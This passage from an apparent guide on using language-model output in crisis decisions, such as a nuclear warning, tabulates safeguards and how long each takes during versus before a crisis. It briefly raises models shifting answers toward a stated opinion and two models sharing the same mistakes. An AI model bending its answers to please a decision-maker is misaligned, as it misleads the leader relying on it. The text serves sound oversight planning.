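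### What fits into minutes

Most of these safeguards have one part that people can carry out during a crisis and another that they must prepare beforehand. The times below are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | During the crisis | Before the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's own judgment first | Under a minute to write down a percentage | Agree that staff will hold back the model's text until then |
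| Neutral question | No extra time | Measure how much a stated opinion changes the model's answers |
| Links and marked passages | A few minutes to check the claim that matters most | Build the links and find out how often marked passages are wrong |
| Rival account | One or two minutes to read | Assign someone to argue for it and practise |
| Second model | Seconds to see whether it disagrees | Count the errors that both models make on past cases |
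| Probability from a classifier | Seconds to read | Test the classifier and give the leader its record |
| Labels and prompt records | Seconds to see which sentences a model wrote | Install software that records this automatically |
| Training and audits | None | All of the work |

With half an hour, a team could do everything in the middle column and still have time to question the analyst. With ten minutes, checking the claim on which the conclusion depends is probably more useful than asking a second model, because it brings in evidence, whereas a second model may just repeat the first one's mistake. An agency that hasn't built links from the assessment to its sources would lose much of the ten minutes looking for the photographs.

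A nuclear warning may leave a leader only a few minutes, which is too little time to test a classifier, learn how often one model's errors overlap with another's, or start distrusting a system after years of good results. If a language model played any part in preparing the material, the leader depends almost entirely on checks that other people made months earlier.
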